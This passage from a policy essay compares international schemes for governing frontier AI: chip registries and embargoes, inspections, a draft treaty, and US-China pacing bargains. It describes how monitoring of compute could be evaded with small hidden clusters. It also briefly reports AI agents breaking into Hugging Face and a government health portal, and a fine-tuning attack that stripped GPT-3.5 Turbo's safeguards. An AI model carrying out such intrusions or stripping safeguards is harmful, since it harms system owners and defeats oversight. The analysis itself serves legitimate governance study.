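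Members would enforce the standard by banning imports from uncertified states if the goods were made using AI, and they could also refuse to sell those states AI chips. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes a precedent in aviation, where the United States bars airlines that do not meet its safety standards from flying into the country. It also notes that the Financial Action Task Force began in the G7 group of rich democracies and now has 40 members, so a small club can set rules that many others come to accept.

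This plan places few demands on its members, because the organisation would examine regulators without needing to send foreign inspectors into data centres. The trade ban would be harder to apply than the aviation rule. An airliner has to land where officials can see it, but a customs officer cannot tell whether a foreign factory used K3 to plan its production. Members would probably have to ban whole categories of goods or accept the exporter's word.

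The outsider could keep its chips and go on running K3, though replacing worn-out ones might become harder. The pressure on it would depend on how much it trades with the members. An exporter of electronics would lose a great deal, while a country already under heavy sanctions would lose almost nothing. North Korea, for example, has been on the Financial Action Task Force's blacklist for more than a decade.

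Military AI is a larger gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that governments often exempt national security from their own rules, for example by banning biological weapons research except for the state's defence programme. Trager co-wrote both papers, and the later one concludes that civilian standards cannot be the foundation for controlling military competition in AI.

### Inspections backed by a chip embargo

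Belfield proposes an International AI Agency combined with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only states that meet the agency's safeguards may import advanced chips in large quantities. The agency would also promote research and spread the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy.

The inspection of a large training run would build on national regulation. The plan has roughly these steps:

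1. The developer notifies its government before training and submits a risk assessment. Regulators might later require their approval as well.
2. The data centre sends auditors anonymised reports on how customers use its chips.
3. Auditors send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditors learn nothing about the work itself.
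4. Inspectors visit the largest sites and examine random racks for signs that someone has tampered with the monitoring.
5. Independent evaluators test the model during and after training, and regulators decide whether the developer may release it.

Belfield keeps the visits narrow because objections to on-site inspection have blocked agreements before. The Soviet Union's resistance to it delayed arms control during the Cold War, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets.

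The agency would need a registry to track the chips. It could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip disappeared, its last recorded holder would be responsible, which would give every company in the supply chain a reason to check its customers. Manufacturers could also build controls into new chips. One control would disable a chip if it stopped receiving signed permissions. Another would limit how fast chips can exchange data, so that a buyer could not link them into a cluster for frontier training.

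A chip could also help to prove where it is. A server sends it a puzzle and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond can be at most 100 km away. If smugglers moved a chip from Europe to China, its replies to a European server would take tens of milliseconds longer. (Belfield writes of a few microseconds, which is far too short.)

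Critics of an IAEA for AI object that AI is intangible software, whereas inspectors can weigh and guard uranium. Belfield replies that the trained model is intangible, but the process that produces it is not. He expected in 2024 that by 2030 a frontier training run could reach 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, which would require tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Nobody could hide such a project, so inspectors could monitor training much as they monitor uranium enrichment.

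The reply is convincing for models that nobody has trained yet, but it depends on developers preventing their theft. Even under this reply, the objection holds for models that already exist. Belfield wrote that no company at the time met even the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees.

He also responds briefly to the complaint that governments do not agree on the danger, saying that tests of new models will supply the evidence. He rejects the claim that the IAEA itself has failed and argues that, according to most assessments, it has been remarkably successful at setting safeguards and detecting violations.

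China is the bigger problem for Belfield's plan. He thinks it would probably not join, because of its rivalry with the United States, its anger over export controls and Western fears of espionage. The agency would then consist of American allies. China, the main country outside it, publishes the strongest open weights and has its own chip industry. An embargo on China would work about as well as the current American export controls.

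The plan would deny the smaller outsider any large new shipment of chips, but the 5,000 it already has lack the new controls, and the agency would have no right to inspect them. The outsider would keep running its copies of K3 but fall further behind the frontier each year. It would have a good reason to join if it wanted to compete, since compliance would let it import chips again, but much less reason if K3 was enough for its purposes.

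### Why non-proliferation may work less well for AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues examine what an AI version of the whole nuclear regime, which they call NPT+, would need. A few powers would keep the technology, deny it to everyone else, agree on rules for its use among themselves, and compensate the states that go without. Its great advantage is that the powers can accept it, because they give up nothing and because tracking goods that cross borders is less intrusive than checking what happens inside a rival's laboratories. Cheating by outsiders also matters less, because a tenth nuclear power would destabilize the world much less than the first one did.

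The IAEA model might work less well for AI than for nuclear technology, because states may be unable to enjoy the benefits of AI without possessing the dangerous inputs. If ordinary businesses need the same chips as weapons researchers, a chip embargo will be very expensive for the countries it excludes, and they will resist it.

AI may also enable small groups to cause mass destruction. This would make non-proliferation more necessary but less reliable, since running a model takes far less equipment than training one, and a few leaks could be enough to give such groups that ability.

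The third reason is that keeping others out of the club does nothing to stop its members from racing each other. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a first strike and retaliate, extra warheads gained them little, and they could agree to reduce their arsenals. But if each advance in AI keeps bringing a large advantage, the club's members will go on racing and cutting corners on safety.

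The obvious remedy is to limit and inspect the great powers too. Emery-Xu and colleagues list arms control treaties since 1868 and find no clear case in which major powers limited the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention is not a clear case because the major powers that signed it had nuclear weapons to rely on. It also had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. The United States accepted limits on missile defence in 1972, when the technology barely worked, and withdrew once it looked more promising. The record is discouraging, although it includes few technologies that their owners feared losing control of.

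### An international monopoly and the Baruch Plan

Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore revive an idea from 1946 that one international body should hold the technology on everyone's behalf. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. A committee chaired by Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, and a board of advisers under David Lilienthal drew up a plan to prevent an atomic arms race. Their Acheson–Lilienthal Report concluded that inspection alone offered "no prospect of security", because national rivalries would defeat it.

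The report proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and thorium, including the mines, and run the dangerous plants itself. Governments and companies could still do harmless work. This would make inspection easier, because any enrichment plant outside the authority's control would be illegal, and inspectors would not have to work out why a country was enriching uranium.

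Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added penalties that no great power could veto, and under his plan the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first and refused to give up its veto, and the negotiations failed.

An AI monopoly would control the supply of advanced chips and perhaps keep its training methods secret. States could still write code and analyse data, but nobody could build the most powerful models without the monopoly. Its inspectors would look for large clusters outside its control, and would not have to judge whether a state's training run was permitted. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest putting its data centres where any major power could destroy them if a rival seized control. Another safeguard would be a technical lock that required the consent of several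 governments to start a training run.

They hope that such a body could deter rivals through its lead alone, without threatening anyone. The outsider with 5,000 chips would have no chance of overtaking it. But in a footnote they concede that a lead is not enough if even modest AI can help rogue groups make biological weapons, which they consider likely. The monopoly would then need some form of global inspection. K3 may or may not be able to help make such weapons, but a later open model could, and a monopoly that had to search every country for copies would lose its main advantage over the other plans.

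The transfer of power would be as hard as it was in 1946. American companies are ahead, so the United States would have to give up its lead, and China would have to give up its own programmes before it could be sure who would really control the monopoly. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a group of states might take control of the body and exclude the rest. They ultimately do not recommend the monopoly. They call NPT+ the most feasible of the multilateral plans but say it is too soon to know which would work best.

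### MIRI's draft treaty

The strictest plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades, and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the costs. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto the decisions of its technical agency.

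The draft sets four main limits:

| What the limit covers | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New training runs | Over 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| New training runs | Over 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty | Over 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Groups of chips | Over 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Owners must keep them in a declared, monitored facility |

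The ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, whose training used about three times that much compute. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict what scale of training will be dangerous. The agency could allow exceptions, such as for medical AI or self-driving cars.

Members would have 120 days to gather their larger clusters into declared facilities, then would update a register of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models. Inspectors would stay on site with cameras and power measurements, and could rerun declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training needs much more communication than running a finished model. If the agency could not tell what a cluster was doing, the owner would have to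 switch it off.

The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. An H100 running 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed performs about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second. Sixteen of them would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore evade the monitoring but would find a banned run impractical.

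That calculation fails if better methods make small runs dangerous, so the draft also restricts research into general improvements in training, methods for spreading a run over many sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

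Precedents for restricting research are not encouraging. Scher and colleagues cite American secrecy rules for nuclear research and export controls on cryptography, but they acknowledge that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, not that it will work. The attempt to control cryptography research failed, and an AI ban would have to cover far more people, in many countries. A treaty would at least give China and the United States the same rules.

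### What the draft would do to non-members

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China halted, the next country would catch up within a couple of years, so they conclude that the halt has to bind everyone. Members would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the machines that make them. Members would also need authorisation to sell them other fairly modern chips, a restriction that would affect far more than AI. A non-member could still rent monitored chips inside a member state, although the coalition could forbid that too.

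If refusal was not enough, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, and then disrupt a project by other means. The draft reserves large-scale AI infrastructure for members and says that joining would benefit countries because they could own chips "without a protective response from other states". These terms are harsher than those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose text did not authorise action against states that never signed it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), expect states to rely on such threats even without a treaty, and to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres.

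Taiwan would need special treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips but many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that the IAEA still inspects its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States. They propose a similar arrangement for chips.

The coalition would first have to find the outsider's 5,000 chips. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty finding one with fewer than 100. The outsider's cluster is between the first two sizes and would draw roughly 7 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres do. The owner could also split it between several buildings.

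With 5,000 chips, the outsider would pass the draft's limit on retraining old models in about 14 hours and its limit on new training runs in about six days. Sanctions take months or years to work, so only an attack could stop a run in time, and only if someone noticed the run. Otherwise the coalition would have to treat possession of the chips as the offence, and might then have to bomb or sabotage a data centre because of what its owner could do with it.

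Even this treaty could not control models whose weights have been released. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained above the 10<sup>24</sup> limit by mid-2025, and accept that nobody can stop people from using the many whose weights are public. The limit on chips would sometimes incidentally prevent people from running a large model without monitoring. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, slightly too little for K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights. But GLM-5.3 fits on five chips, so anyone could run it on a cluster that the treaty leaves unmonitored.

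This weakness mattered less in 2025, when Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously pose such a danger in use. They warned that once someone trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would need to control use as well as training, with more invasive measures. GLM-5.3's skill at writing exploits is far from catastrophic, but it suggests that open models are moving in that direction.

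Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the draft treaty also has drawbacks: members would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspectors would see secrets, and governments would gain powers they could abuse. They think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more. The draft allows lighter inspection of sensitive military and intelligence data centres, which would make it easier for states to sign, but a state would be most likely to hide a forbidden project in those places.

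### Whether controlling the largest runs is enough

Each stricter plan takes something more from the outsider and asks more of the members.

| Plan | New chips for the outsider | Its 5,000 chips | The weights it has downloaded | What members must accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No limit | No limit | No limit | Audits of leading developers |
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | Members may refuse to sell | No limit | Use costs it some export markets | Reviews of their regulators |
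| Belfield | No large shipments | No limit | No limit | A chip registry and inspections of large data centres |
| Monopoly described by Emery-Xu and colleagues | The monopoly controls supply | Tracking, if anyone can find them | No limit without global inspection | No frontier training of their own |
| Scher and colleagues | Members normally refuse to sell | Sanctions, then disruption | Use remains possible on small clusters | Permanent inspectors, a halt in training and limits on research |

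Horowitz and Kahn's objection, that AI has no input as controllable as enriched uranium, is strongest against the plans in the middle of the table, which rely on denying supplies. An outsider with enough chips for its purpose can ignore suppliers. The objection has less force against MIRI's draft, because sanctions and sabotage do not require a monopoly on any input. But the coalition would then depend on its members' willingness to attack a country that had not signed the agreement, and it could not threaten the nuclear powers in the same way without risking a much larger war.

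In October, Vadim Kozyulin, a political scientist at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, raised a more sweeping objection. Quoted in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he considers an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. He finds calls for a complete ban politically understandable but thinks verifying one is practically impossible, because developers may keep their most advanced work secret, AI has both civilian and military uses, and its many users can build it into all kinds of systems.

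Most of these points are about the use of AI, where they are persuasive because no agency could monitor everyone who runs a model. They matter less for frontier training, which Belfield says only five to ten very large companies can afford. Each of these companies trains a new generation of models only once every year or two. An agency that monitored only those training runs could ignore nearly all of AI's users and most of its developers. Secrecy is a stronger objection, since a state could hide a cluster of a few thousand chips, though probably not one of a hundred thousand.

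The dispute is therefore about whether smaller training runs can be left alone. Belfield wants the threshold to rise over time, so that it covers only the few largest runs of each generation. Scher and colleagues set the initial threshold a hundred times lower and expect to have to lower it further if research continues. The rising threshold suits an agency that wants to examine each new capability where it first appears. It cannot keep that capability from others for long, because the compute needed to reproduce it falls every year. The lower threshold would restrict access for longer, but it requires the inspectors, the research bans and the threats against non-members.

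Controlling only the largest training runs would protect people only until someone published the weights of a comparable model, as Zhipu did within months of Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview. An agency could lengthen this delay by requiring developers to get approval before publishing weights. Belfield's last step, in which the regulator decides on release, would do this in member states. But he expects China to stay out, in which case the requirement would not apply to Zhipu or Moonshot.

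## Slowing down together and sharing technology in return for restraint

Some proposals ask the leading AI developers to slow down rather than focus on keeping AI from others. Members of such an agreement need not deny each other anything, but they still have to worry about anyone who does not slow down. How long members can safely hold back depends on how far behind the others are and what keeps them from catching up.

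### How long a lead allows the leaders to slow

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China, because beyond that point Chinese projects that have not slowed "will pull ahead". Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes this passage in ChinaTalk.

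Suppose the rivals are L months behind, measured in progress at the leaders' normal speed. The leaders slow to a fraction s of that speed, and the rivals move at a fraction r. The lead then shrinks by r − s months every month, so the rivals draw level after

t = L / (r − s) months.

80,000 Hours put China's lag at about six and a half months. If the leaders work at half speed and the rivals do not slow at all, the rivals catch up after 6.5 / 0.5 = 13 months. In that time the leaders make 6.5 months of progress instead of 13, which gives them 6.5 extra months for safety work. At 80% of normal speed, the leaders could continue for 32.5 months before the rivals caught up, but the total delay would still be 6.5 months. As Amodei says, the total delay always equals the lead if rivals stay at full speed.

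The rivals may slow down too, because they learn from the leaders' models. Suppose that a share d of their progress depends on the leaders' outputs and falls in step with the leaders' speed. Then r = 1 − d(1 − s), and the total delay before the rivals draw level rises from L to

L / (1 − d) months.

If half of the rivals' progress depends on the leaders, the rivals slow to three quarters of their speed when the leaders slow to half. The rivals then need 26 months to catch up, and the leaders gain 13 months. Estimates of the lead differ widely, so the table gives the time to catch up for three possible leads.

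| Lead at the start | Rivals at full speed | Rivals at three quarters speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 6.5 months | 13 months | 26 months |
| 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |

These figures assume that all the leading companies slow equally. If one American company carried on at full speed, the others would face the same pressure from it as from China. The figures also assume that the rivals keep the same speed until they reach the frontier. The rivals would probably slow as they approached it, because they would have less left to copy and would need more compute for their own experiments. But Beijing might respond to an American slowdown by spending more.

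Defences against distillation increase the lead, but they also make the rivals less dependent on the leaders, so a slowdown by the leaders holds the rivals back less. If the defences raised the lead from 6.5 to 9 months but cut the dependent share from a half to a quarter, the total delay would fall from 13 months to 12. Chip controls don't have this drawback in the short run, because they slow the rivals' own work.

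### Whether any lead would feel large enough

Qian doubts that American policymakers would ever use their lead to slow down. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that stricter export controls and defences against distillation would make the United States more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Amodei's essay does not give a number either, and recommends keeping the lead "as large as possible".

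Official statements fit her description. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American labs must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also proposes extending the lead, to gain time for managing risks and to strengthen America's negotiating position.

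Qian argues that much of the fear of China comes from advantages that matter little at the frontier:

- **Talent:** Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones.
- **Electricity:** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips and memory to turn the extra power into computing.
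- **Data:** Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so developers in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. Recent gains also depend more on specialised data for later training, which Chinese laboratories still buy.

Her evidence about attitudes in Washington is anecdotal, but she identifies a real gap in the case for pacing. A larger lead allows a longer slowdown, so it is reasonable to want one. But if the leaders never decide how much of their lead to use, they will keep all of it. They could solve this by deciding in advance how much of the lead to hold in reserve. With a lead of 6.5 months and a reserve of three, they could give up 3.5 months of progress.

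Her reassurance about electricity also depends on excluding China from advanced chips. If China could buy or make enough of them, its power supply would become a serious advantage, and a slowdown by American companies alone would be riskier.

### Auditors inside the leading companies

If the rivals slow at the same rate as the leaders, r equals s and the lead never shrinks. The leaders then no longer need a large lead, but they need evidence that the rivals are slowing.

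On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. They offer this as an alternative to the futuristic technology that sceptics think a deal with China would need to prevent cheating.

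Auditors with such access could compare a company's computing records with its research plans and question its staff. This would reveal more about what the company's chips are doing than counting them, which reveals little. But auditors can examine only the companies they know about, so the proposal works best while frontier training needs clusters too large to hide. It becomes less reliable as better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous model requires.

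Chatham House, a British research institute, thinks enforceable agreements are politically unworkable for both China and the United States at present. China cannot accept outsiders' access to confidential weights and training processes, and the United States has little reason to bind its companies internationally when it can regulate them at home. Chatham House thinks a durable system may emerge only after a crisis. Auditors could also carry secrets from one company to another, so each side would have to decide whether learning more about its rival is worth the added risk of exposing its own methods.

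If the United States and China slowed down together, the countries behind them could still catch up. If the next country were 24 months behind, for example, the two could work at half speed for four years before that country, working at full speed, drew level. They could lengthen this period by refusing to sell it chips, and would shorten it by publishing the weights of strong models. Restraint by both leaders would remove their need to keep technology from each other, but they would still need to keep it from other countries.

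### The dialogue between the United States and China

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, using President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In their statements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces, both governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits, hold another round of talks by the end of November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

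The governments have not published rules for the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo suggests one trigger could be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

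Bessent described wider aims on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. Bessent said that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

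The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, writes that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work either.

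None of these measures commits either country to slow its AI development, and they need very little excludability. An incident report is useful to both governments even if a third country has the same technology, and each government can keep officers in charge of its own weapons whatever others do. This helps explain why Washington and Beijing could agree on these measures while competing for the lead.

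Exclusion can make restraint harder to agree on. The new American rule on renting chips abroad took effect that same week, on the day Trump met Xi. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington went further. In October 2025 China had answered other American export restrictions with sweeping controls on rare earths, minerals that many electronics manufacturers need. Guo Shan, an economist quoted by CNA, thinks the scandal over chips allegedly diverted to China has probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety, because Beijing no longer knows whom to talk to in a divided administration.

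The two leaders also described their aims differently. Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them, which would bring the talks closer to pacing. But Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

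### A bargain between a leader and a laggard

A state that is behind might agree to stop racing if the leader gave it something in return. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse such a bargain in a preliminary paper. Their model has two states that accumulate basic AI knowledge, and either may eventually discover "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. Each period has four steps:

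1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν. If the discovery goes beyond what either state knew, it has probability θ of being transformative AI.
3. Research also causes an accident with probability φ, and each accident costs both states λ.
4. The state with more knowledge decides how much of it to share.

A piece of knowledge gives a state α per period if only that state has it, or α/2 if both states have it. The state that wins the race gains τ in every later period, and the other loses κ.

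Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares one older discovery with the laggard, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps only the final breakthrough to itself. If the laggard does research or the leader stops sharing, both return to racing permanently.

Each shared discovery lowers the leader's payoff by α/2 per period and raises the laggard's by the same amount. The leader accepts this loss because it is now certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gains a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader experiments and the laggard receives technology that has already been tested.

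Whether the states keep the bargain depends on the gap between leader and laggard. If basic AI is worth little, a large gap is enough to prevent a race, because a distant laggard gives up even without a deal. If basic AI is worth more and the stakes of winning are high, the gap may have to fall within a middle range. A laggard that is too close would rather try to win, while a leader that is too far ahead has little to fear from a race and would stop sharing. In one numerical example, both states keep the bargain only when the leader is two discoveries ahead. The laggard breaks it if the gap is one, and the leader breaks it if the gap is three or more. If basic AI is valuable enough compared with the harm from accidents, the states won't both keep the bargain at any gap.

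The bargain can be self-enforcing because sharing keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race. Paying the laggard money instead would not achieve this. If the leader paid in instalments, it could stop once the laggard had fallen too far behind to catch up, and a laggard that foresaw this would not agree. If the leader paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and keep racing.

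This result conflicts with the advice to keep the lead as large as possible. A larger lead gives American companies more room to slow down alone, but it may also remove their reason to offer China anything. The model does not convert discoveries into months, so we cannot use it to judge whether the present gap is suitable for a bargain.

*The IAEA Solution* also finds that neither side needs perfect monitoring. To cheat on a large scale, a laggard would have to hire staff and acquire resources, which others would probably notice. Small-scale cheating matters less, and the chance to cheat a little may even encourage a laggard to join the agreement. This argument is weaker for AI if the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, because small-scale cheating then becomes more dangerous each year.

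The laggard must also accept that the leader will win. China has said that it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead. The knowledge in a shared model also helps with building transformative AI, so each transfer brings the laggard closer to the breakthrough it has promised not to pursue. The nuclear bargain offered countries help with power stations in return for giving up bombs, and those two technologies are easier to separate.

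### Why the reward must be excludable too

The leader can reward restraint only with something that the laggard could not get otherwise. The model assumes that the leader decides whether the laggard receives each discovery. Suppose instead that a share x of the discoveries leaks, or that someone else publishes an equivalent. The laggard then gets the benefit of those discoveries whether or not it keeps its promise, and the average reward for compliance falls from α/2 to

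(1 − x) α/2

per discovery in each period. In the numerical example α is 0.9 and a benefit loses 5% of its value for each period of waiting, so one shared discovery is worth 0.45 / 0.05 = 9, or nine times the cost of a period's research. If the laggard can download four fifths of the discoveries anyway, the average reward is only 1.8. If it can download all of them, it has no reason to hold back.

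If the United States offered a model no better than Kimi K3, neither China nor anyone else would agree to restraint in return, because K3 is already available for download. Even a more valuable reward would not stay valuable, because any given AI capability soon becomes cheap, so a reward based on access to AI would have to keep pace with the frontier.

Chips remain excludable, but Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H200s that Washington offered, and in November Bessent reported few Chinese orders. A state that fears dependence may refuse a reward that its rival controls. Access to a closed model raises the same fear, because the leader provides it over time and can end it once the laggard has fallen behind. Unpublished methods are better suited to an exchange of technology for restraint, since the laggard keeps them if the deal collapses, but the leader cannot stop the laggard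 from passing them on.

In "Chips for Peace" (2024), Cullen O'Keefe proposes a coalition of states that would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. Members would also use tools such as controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undermining the arrangement. The plan depends on excludability in two ways, because members must be able to withhold the benefits from states that do not cooperate and to stop those states from building their own frontier models.

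Gomes prefers to leave weights open and put safeguards in the chips that run the models. He sees monitored cloud computing with subsidised access as a compromise between open weights and restriction alone. It would let auditors see more AI use, although people determined to evade oversight would still go elsewhere. Cloud access suits an exchange of technology for restraint better than the open weights he prefers, because a provider can refuse computing time to a state that breaks its promises but cannot withdraw published weights.

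Such a service would have to restrict or inspect how users retrain the model, as well as check who has an account. Gomes cites researchers who removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's own customisation service, with only ten training examples and at a cost of less than $0.20.

Subsidised computing would also appeal most to countries that could not join a frontier race. The reward could still persuade smaller countries not to host data centres for states outside the agreement. But China, whose restraint matters most, depends least on the reward. The nuclear bargain had less of this problem because it could influence countries with a realistic path to a bomb. Stafford and Trager think civil nuclear assistance helped persuade Egypt not to develop nuclear weapons and Ukraine not to keep them.

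### Standards for technology that is already widespread

Horowitz and Kahn, writing in AI Frontiers, want governments to set standards for AI's many uses rather than keep trying to build a nuclear-style regime. They point to bodies that already manage widely available technologies, including the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Telecommunication Union and the US Food and Drug Administration. They add that existing institutions cover most areas where people might use AI, from bank loans to weapons testing, so governments could update these institutions instead of creating a new one.

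This approach can work without an excludable input when members have their own reasons to comply. Countries that share radio frequencies, for example, need to agree on who uses which, because a station that ignores the plan can suffer interference as well as cause it. Other standards rely on shutting violators out of a market or service. An airline that ignores safety rules may lose the right to land abroad, and a drug company needs approval before it can sell a new medicine in the United States. AI standards could put the same kind of pressure on companies that want to sell to hospitals, banks or governments.

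A criminal group that runs a downloaded model needs no landing rights or access to a market. If its use of AI could cause a catastrophe, standards protect everyone else only by reducing the number of actors who might cause one. Suppose that 100 independent actors each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%.

If 90 of them adopt standards that remove their risk entirely, the chance falls to about 10%. Partial compliance can therefore greatly reduce the risk even when one actor is enough to cause the harm. But those who refuse are likely to be the most reckless. If the remaining ten each have a 5% chance of causing the harm, the overall chance is still about 40%.

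Horowitz and Kahn doubt that the danger is this large. They say it is uncertain whether AI would help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction, and compare it with other ways of spreading such knowledge, such as training more physicists. They also consider superintelligence an unproven idea. If they are right, harm from AI will mostly resemble harm from unsafe aircraft or drugs, which standards can reduce without reaching every user.

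Events since their article appeared in June 2025 support part of their case. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a leading company, as did an agent that, according to the Australian government, breached one of its health data portals. Testing rules and compulsory incident reports would apply directly to such a company. These measures would not restrain the hackers who used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, because they were already breaking the law and had no licence or market access to lose.
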